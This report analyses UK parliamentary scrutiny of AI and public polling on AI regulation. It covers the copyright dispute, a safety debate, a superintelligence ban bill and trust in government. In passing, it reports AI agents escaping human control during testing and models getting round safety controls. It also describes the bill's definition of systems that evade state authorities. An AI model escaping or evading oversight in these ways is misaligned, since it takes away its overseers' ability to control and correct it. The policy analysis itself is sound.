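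This is not improper if members are open about it, as Hunt and Mohamed were. Trade associations and charities also draft amendments, and backbenchers have no government lawyers to help them. But members who get their information from a campaign will hear its best evidence and few of the counterarguments. AI companies have less need to build relationships with backbenchers because they can speak directly to ministers, as two did to Burnham in November 2026.

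### Copyright and the Data (Use and Access) Act

Parliament's longest argument about AI was over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mainly dealt with other matters, such as sharing customer data and verifying people's identity. Baroness Kidron wanted the bill to make AI companies reveal which copyrighted works they had used to train their models. Writers and musicians could then find out whether a company had used their work and ask for payment.

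Peers voted for versions of this duty several times in spring 2025, and MPs rejected each one. At one point the Commons majority invoked its special rights over public money, arguing that enforcing the duty would cost the state money. The bill became law in June 2025 without the duty. The government instead accepted a requirement to publish, within nine months, a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects.

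Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that AI and copyright dominated the final exchanges between the Houses, although this was never really an AI bill. The outcome resembles that of the schools bill a year later, except that peers won only a duty to report on copyright, rather than the stronger duty to act that they won on social media.

Members could follow this argument without understanding neural networks, because it was about companies copying books without paying. The people affected were also well organised and explained their case well. Chris Evans, a Labour MP who chairs a parliamentary group for writers, told the Commons that the average British writer earns £7,000 a year and that more than half of novelists fear AI will replace their work entirely. Nobody can yet speak as the victim of a loss of control over AI, which may be one reason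 peers have not fought ministers as hard over the testing of frontier models.

### Ninety minutes on AI safety

Mohamed's debate on 10 December 2025 took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can discuss a subject but not vote on it. He defined the subject as the possibility of AI systems directly harming or killing people, including by escaping human control. He spoke for more than 20 minutes, including interruptions, and the chair then limited other backbenchers to three minutes each (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

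Twelve backbenchers spoke in 38 minutes, an average of about three minutes each, which is hardly long enough to describe a risk, let alone test a minister's policy on it. They raised, among other things, sign language, fake pornography, bank fraud, homework, novels and the low hourly rates that chatbots suggest to women. Most of these are real problems and some are serious, but only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru spent his whole speech on controlling the most advanced systems.

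Members' knowledge varied widely. Jim Shannon, a Democratic Unionist, said he knew "very little" about AI and that technology was over his head in many ways. He then gave a clear account of criminals in Northern Ireland who had cloned people's voices to ask their relatives for emergency money. He knew about this because worried constituents bring suspicious messages to his office.

Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, learned first-hand about the trade-off AI companies face between making a chatbot safe and making it useful. In August 2025 a local company built a chatbot that answered constituents in his voice. With loose restrictions it was interesting to talk to, but it wrote dating profiles on request and people could make it say untrue things. Tightening the restrictions made it safer but much less useful. Sewards read thousands of transcripts himself, found that the system created more work than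 it saved, and shut it down.

The most substantial disagreement was over what the law should cover. Wrigley argued that regulating AI as a technology would be like regulating the wheel instead of the car. He thought most of the harms his colleagues had described were old ones that AI made quicker and easier, so Parliament should regulate how people use it. Narayan agreed with much of this in his reply. The argument works well for fraud and fake pictures, but not for a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use, as OpenAI's agents did seven months later.

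Mohamed also told the minister that the AI Security Institute depended on companies' good will, the weakness that caused the trouble of autumn 2026. Shockat Adam, another independent, asked for a stronger statutory remit for the institute, and Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, asked whether an AI bill would make companies submit frontier models for evaluation before release. Nine months later, news emerged that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1.

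Narayan replied that the institute had tested more than 30 models and was the best in the world at forming partnerships with companies. He did not say what would happen if a partner refused. He said the government did not speculate about future legislation. Emily Darlington, a member of the majority party on the science committee, tried to interrupt when he had about two minutes left, and he offered to continue the conversation outside. MPs then agreed without a vote that they had "considered AI safety", which did not commit the government to any action.

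At least three MPs, with some help from campaigners, saw the problem in time and asked for roughly the right remedy. They knew enough, but they couldn't make the minister answer. A select committee would have given them a better chance, because its members can keep asking.

### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

Sobel, the Labour MP who had proposed the emergency shut-off power, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. His PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argues that developers do not know how to control such a system, so it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Sobel cited the view of Geoffrey Irving, whom he described as the AI Security Institute's chief scientist until recently, that the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. He acknowledged that a British ban might not produce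 an international agreement, but thought it would force the government to face the problem.

ControlAI wrote the bill and, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, had support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The published text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

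Under this definition, a court would not have to measure intelligence, but the definition may cover too much. A hacking agent that could disable every police computer might qualify, although few people would call it superintelligent. Also, nobody can be sure that a system meets the definition until someone has built it, which the bill is meant to prevent.

The draft therefore also restricts what it calls precursors, the things a developer would need along the way:

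- Resources: ministers would have to monitor the supply of computing power, and large providers would have to record who uses it and report suspicions.
- Skills: developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology on its own.
- Accelerants: it would be a crime to let AI systems carry out AI research with substantial autonomy.

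An individual who tried to develop superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could pay a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

The third restriction, which would probably matter soonest, would let AI companies use their models to help build new ones only if a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage. Companies already use models this way, and the institute's November letter to Burnham was about where that might lead. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have to check its research against the rule, while a rival in California would not. The bill also obliges ministers to seek a global ban, which a supporter could say is meant to address this problem, but the companies could move their work long before anyone signed one.

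The restriction on skills could also hinder defenders. In 2026, government teams used frontier models to find hundreds of flaws in their own code. A company that deliberately makes a model better at finding such flaws may also make it better at exploiting them, which could count under the draft as helping to develop superintelligence.

The draft would have benefited from a committee stage. It leaves ministers to set by regulation the precautions developers must take and the fine for ignoring them, with no upper limit on the fine. The clause on fines refers to the wrong subsection, which covers how often ministers must review their assessment of the risks. Such slips are easy to correct, but they remained even though an experienced lawyer had helped with the text.

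More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on 11 September in support of the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government had already refused to support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

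Without that support, the bill had almost no chance. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says that private members' bills very rarely become law, and Ten Minute Rule bills do worse than most. MPs who win a ballot get priority on the Fridays set aside for private members' bills. Other bills usually come up at the end of the day, when there is no time for debate and any MP can stop a bill by calling "Object". On 4 July 2025, for example, MPs stopped one bill after another this way, including bills on ticket sales and on lawsuits meant to silence critics (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

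The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on Friday 13 November 2026. It most likely met the same objection or moved to a later Friday, and by early December there was no sign that MPs had debated it. But the bill got the government to state its position in public. About five weeks after Sobel introduced it, ministers added their own AI clause to the cyber security bill. They were also responding to the summer's incidents, so his influence is hard to judge.

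Other members have tried the same route with less ambitious proposals. Holmes's bill on AI regulation passed through the Lords between November 2023 and May 2024, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* records, and fell when Sunak called an election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but it got no further than its first reading. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, won a place in the ballot, so his bill has a better chance. It would make operators of some automated online software register and, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026), set rules for how that software gets access to other people's material online, so it may revive part of the copyright dispute.

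### Onwurah's letter to Narayan

Four days before Sobel introduced his bill, Onwurah wrote to Narayan on behalf of the science committee. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models thoroughly before release, and what it had discussed with them about stopping models from getting round safety controls. She also asked what the breach at Hugging Face meant for Britain's whole approach to AI safety. These are good questions because each is hard to answer by describing existing policy.

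The second half of the letter was about Matt Clifford, who had advised Sunak and Starmer on AI. He chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious and risky research, much of it involving AI. Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it. She also asked how ARIA would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by recusing the chair from particular decisions.

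Stepping out of decisions works when a conflict of interest affects a few of them. It works less well when much of what an organisation funds involves AI, because the chair would either miss a large part of the job or learn a lot about the work of Anthropic's possible competitors. The government could reply that very few people understand both frontier AI and public research funding, and that it would lose most of them if it banned any link with industry. That argument supports letting Clifford advise ARIA more strongly than it supports letting him chair it while an AI company pays him to influence governments.

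The question was more awkward because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 three days earlier without giving it to the AI Security Institute, though this was not yet public.

Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it. Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September dealt with the escaped agents. In October the government said it would look at how companies might report near misses, which suggests it did not think existing reporting was adequate. A committee chair cannot make a minister answer fully, but a public letter with a deadline makes it obvious when the minister has not.

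### Written questions and AI

Written parliamentary questions are the easiest way for a member to get information from a department. MPs can submit up to 20 online each sitting day. The Commons Procedure Committee reported in September 2026 that the number of questions had doubled between 2024 and 2025. According to UK Parliament's *Procedure Committee proposes overhaul of the Written Parliamentary Questions system* (2026), the government answered 80,810 in 2025 at an average cost of £219 each, or £17.7 million in all, slightly more than the annual budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

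A small number of MPs ask a disproportionate share of the questions. An MP who submitted the maximum of 20 on each of 150 sitting days would ask 3,000 questions a year and cost the government about £657,000. The committee said such heavy use crowds out members who ask questions sparingly. It also heard that people treat the number of questions as a measure of how hard an MP works, and that some MPs use questions for routine research that the Commons Library could do better.

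The Spectator Australia's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reported in June that Commons clerks blamed AI for the increase and were introducing their own AI tool to find questions at least 80 per cent similar to earlier ones. A Conservative source complained that the tool would be used to block questions. The article is a gossip column and gives no count of AI-written questions.

AI is a plausible explanation for the rise in questions, since a chatbot can turn a news story into 20 of them in seconds. But the 2024 election could also explain it. The election closed Parliament for several weeks, which made that year's total unusually low, and brought in hundreds of new MPs who wanted to look active. Questions to very different departments rose by similar amounts, 97 per cent for health and 92 per cent for the Home Office, which fits a general cause but does not show that the cause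 was AI. A fairer test would compare 2025 with a full year before ChatGPT and check whether the most prolific MPs' questions had become more alike.

The Procedure Committee welcomed the use of AI in processing questions, and accepted it as a drafting aid if MPs and ministers remain fully responsible for what they submit. It wants departments to give fuller answers in return for restraint from MPs. It recommended a public record, updated monthly, of how well each department performs, and said that ministers must never withhold information from an MP that they would have to release under freedom of information law.

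The answers on AI show why MPs might want that. In November 2025 a Lords minister was asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligence that threatened national security. The minister began by saying that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that ministers must take the possibility seriously. Three weeks later, Narayan began his answer to an MP's question about monitoring and regulating superintelligence with the same sentence. Both answers are on Parallel Parliament. Departments have good reason to be consistent, and at £219 an answer they can't be expected to write each one from scratch. But a stock paragraph lets a minister reply without engaging with what the member asked, and many near-identical questions give officials an excuse to use one.

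One well-chosen question can still be more useful than hundreds of automatic ones. In February 2026 an MP asked how the technology department defined loss of control over AI, and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan began the answer, published on Parallel Parliament, by saying that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the AI Security Institute was researching it. In November a minister still could not give Onwurah an example of the "loss of oversight or control" in the government's own clause of the cyber security bill.

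## What the public thinks of government's ability to control AI

Voters are even less able than MPs to check what ministers say about AI, but they decide who the ministers are. Most voters want stricter rules on AI. In a large survey in December 2025, four in five respondents did not trust the government's ability to control the technology.

Reports of polls often don't separate whether people want AI regulated, who they want to regulate it, and whether they think the government can. Someone may strongly want an AI law and still expect ministers to bungle it.

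### Support for regulation

The most careful British survey is *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a publicly funded project by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The National Centre for Social Research surveyed 3,513 adults for it between 25 October and 24 November 2024. The centre recruits its panel at random, while most commercial pollsters rely on volunteers, and 62 per cent of the people it invited took part.

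Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72 per cent of respondents chose laws that prohibit some uses and guide the rest, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. They could choose as many answers as they liked. The result is usually summarised as 72 per cent wanting AI laws, and even NatCen's own summary, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, says that 72 per cent "support laws regulating AI use". The question was narrower than that. A person might find such a law reassuring but think its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and another might want the law but never feel comfortable with AI.

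Sippy, Margetts, Modhvadia and colleagues (2025) analysed the same answers in the AI chapter of *British Social Attitudes 42*, so the 72 per cent reported there is not independent evidence. They found that left and right differed little on the subject. Laws would reassure 76 per cent of people with left-wing views and 70 per cent of those with right-wing views, and income and digital skills predicted the answers better than politics did.

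Later polls asked about regulation more directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute ran another poll in late 2025, which its associate director describes in *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a report from Diffusion, uses data collected by YouGov and also tests political messages. Opinium's poll for a radio station appeared in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

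| Poll | Adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker, late 2025 | 1,928 | Should AI products wait until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down? | 89% agreed |
| Stone, December 2025 | 2,774 | Stronger laws to make AI safe, or voluntary industry guidelines? | 85% to 10% |
| LBC, September 2026 | Not reported | More regulation of AI, or less? | 69% to 6% |

The majorities are large enough to make the basic finding reliable. In Opinium's September poll, 37 per cent also wanted companies to pause work on the most powerful systems until better safeguards exist, and 18 per cent wanted them to stop altogether. Together, that is 55 per cent of respondents who wanted something much stricter than any bill ministers have considered. The poll was taken just after an Anthropic researcher and the King had both given stark warnings about AI, so some of this concern may fade.

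None of these questions included the risk that worries ministers most, losing access to American models. Support would probably fall if they did, though nobody knows by how much.

### How the question changes the answer

The share wanting stricter rules was 16 points lower in September 2026 than in December 2025, although public alarm had grown. YouGov found that one person in three now names AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). The polls' wording explains the drop better than a change of mind does. Laws that make AI "safe and secure" are hard to oppose, especially when the alternative is trusting the industry, while "more regulation" can sound like paperwork. A quarter of Opinium's respondents chose neither more nor less regulation,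 but only about one in 20 of Diffusion's chose neither of the options they were given.

The gap is much wider on whether AI threatens humanity. In December 2025, 75 per cent of the 1,287 adults YouGov surveyed were concerned that AI could eventually pose such a threat. In autumn 2026, only 19 per cent of the 2,000 adults Censuswide surveyed considered AI a "threat to humanity", according to TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*. Being concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity is a much weaker view than considering it a threat. The two polls could give opposite impressions of public opinion if quoted separately, even if each were quoted accurately.

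People can agree with both sides in the same survey. Parker reports that 89 per cent put safety before speed, and that 38 per cent thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI "even if this means lighter rules". If everyone answered both questions, at least 27 per cent agreed with both statements. A minister who wanted lighter rules could have asked only the second question and announced that nearly two in five people supported them.

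Poll sponsors choose the questions and the headline, so they rarely need to falsify anything. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants faster adoption of AI, surveyed more than 3,700 adults in 2025. It found that 38 per cent saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20 per cent as an opportunity, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. The institute treated this as an obstacle to adoption, and the subtitle of its report, *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), is about building trust to speed up adoption. Parker treats much the same anxiety as a reason to legislate, and it is impossible to determine from the polls alone which of them is right.

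### Whom people want to regulate AI

When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who should be most responsible for making sure people use AI safely, 58 per cent chose an independent regulator and 58 per cent chose the companies that develop it, so some must have chosen both. Adults under 45 leaned towards the companies and those over 55 towards a regulator.

People may hold AI companies responsible without trusting them. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 per cent of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52 per cent for arms manufacturers. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators, not just companies, could stop the use of a product that risked serious harm.

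YouGov figures from 2025 are higher still. City AM reported that 95 per cent wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI and 90 per cent wanted companies to get approval before training frontier models. Nearly four in five supported a new AI regulator, and three quarters would give the AI Security Institute legal powers. The article quotes the campaign group ControlAI but does not give the question wording, the sample or who paid for the poll. If the same people answered each question, at least 15 per cent wanted a shutdown power but did not support a new regulator. Figures like these show that almost nobody objects to control in principle, but they are a poor guide to which institution people would accept.

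The public seems to want some distance between the regulator and ministers. Parker found that 89 per cent thought independent regulation important, and 84 per cent worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. In the *British Social Attitudes* chapter, a government regulator's approval would reassure 58 per cent of people on the left and 55 per cent on the right, which is 15 to 18 points fewer than laws would reassure.

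### Whether people think the government is able

The figure of four in five comes from the same Diffusion survey, in which 80 per cent distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48 per cent who did not trust it at all. Only 18 per cent had any trust in it. The survey took place under Keir Starmer, before the incidents of 2026 and Andy Burnham's warning to MPs, so it does not measure trust in the present government.

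It is also unclear what people meant by their answer. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the online version of Stone's report, argues that people think the government is competent enough to act but fear that the industry has too much influence over it. If so, many of the 80 per cent doubt ministers' willingness to act more than their ability. A civil servant in one of the focus groups complained that the bodies advising on AI policy were full of people from frontier companies. The focus groups support this interpretation, but a few conversations cannot show how many of the 2,774 people surveyed held the same view.

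Others may have doubted that any government could control AI. The AI Security Institute has a low opinion of current safety techniques, so one of its scientists might have answered "not at all" while thinking highly of British officials.

### AI and distrust of government in general

Diffusion compares its 80 per cent with the 59 per cent who distrust the government in general, a figure it takes from the Ada Lovelace Institute. It concludes that people have even less confidence in government on AI. This may be right, but the 21-point gap is unreliable because the two figures come from different surveys. Only about 2 per cent of Diffusion's respondents were undecided, so its question probably offered no neutral answer. Fewer people would have counted as distrustful if it had.

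General trust in government is low. In a survey for Brunel University in November 2024, 990 British adults rated their trust in the government at an average of 2.85 on a seven-point scale, and their trust in other people at 3.52. An official survey in 2023 found that roughly a quarter of adults trusted the government and about the same share trusted Parliament. The figure of 18 per cent on AI is only a little lower, so most of the doubt about AI policy looks like ordinary distrust of government applied to a new subject. To measure the part that is specific to AI, a pollster would have to ask the same people, on the same scale, how much they trust the government to control AI, immigration and a flu epidemic.

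People trust the state more with some tasks than with others. DSIT (2026) surveyed more than 30,000 people and found 72 per cent comfortable with the government using data to find patterns and trends, against 54 per cent for businesses. Confidence is lower when the question mentions AI. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll for the innovation charity Nesta in which 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. The consultancy EY got a similar result, 41 per cent, when it asked about government agencies managing AI-related data (ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*). More than twice as many people trust the government to use AI well as trust it to control AI, which suggests that some of the doubt about control is about the size of the task.

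### AI in place of politicians

*Democracy by algorithm?*, the Brunel study by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), examined whether people in Britain and Japan who distrust politicians would prefer AI. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI from 1 (none) to 5 (complete).

| Average support, out of 5 | UK (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps parliamentarians take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
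| AI or robots take decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the second idea the lowest possible score, and almost half gave the first idea that score. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the original British sample because they did not answer every question or said they didn't know, so opinion may be less settled than these figures suggest.

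British respondents who trusted the government more were slightly more supportive of MPs getting help from AI. After accounting for their other attitudes, support was only about 0.3 points higher at the top of the trust scale than at the bottom. Support for AI replacing politicians' decisions did not clearly differ between respondents with low and high trust.

The Tony Blair Institute proposed in September 2026 that governments use AI to identify threats and test policies while politicians make the final decision, The National reported. That is closer to what the public will accept, but few people were enthusiastic about even this kind of help in 2024.

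### What distrust is evidence of

Trust depends on who is asked as well as on the government. In Diffusion's survey, 31 per cent of people from ethnic minorities trusted the government on AI, compared with 16 per cent of White British people. Both groups were judging the same government, so at least one group's level of trust must be a poor measure of its competence.

Most people also have little evidence on which to judge. Only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and far fewer can have seen how the AI Security Institute tests a model. But DSIT found that 82 per cent of people who used the government's digital services had a positive experience, though this was before the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Good government websites and a general dislike of politicians are both weak evidence about whether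 a government can oversee OpenAI.

In a 2026 survey of technology workers, who know more about AI than the public does, the advisory firm Teneo found that 64 per cent thought public debate about AI was poorly informed, and 66 per cent thought people would worry more if they understood what AI could do. Hale, in *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'*, presents this as doubt about whether MPs understand AI. But MPs are only part of the public debate, and the article does not give the number of workers surveyed. Technology workers may also be good judges of what politicians say about AI in public without knowing what officials tell ministers in private. MPs' own doubts about their understanding of AI are more direct evidence, though also weak.

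Polls are much better evidence of legitimacy, meaning whether people accept the government's right to decide for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that half the public did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27 per cent did. After a serious incident, ministers might have to ask people to believe that a system was safe again, or to accept the shutdown of a data centre on evidence that officials could not publish. If too few people believed ministers, the government could fail even with excellent scientists.

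Public opinion also creates political pressure, though perhaps less than campaigners hope. Diffusion found that people leaving Labour were more worried about AI than those staying, and argued that this anxiety was "reshaping the electoral map", though it acknowledged that AI was not the only cause. People who abandon a governing party are probably unhappy with it about many things, and AI may be only one of them. When the Office for National Statistics asked in June 2026 about the main issues facing the country, the most common answers were the cost of living, at 88 per cent, the NHS and the economy (ONS). Voters can want an AI law and still choose a party because of food prices, which may be why two prime ministers have been able to delay one.
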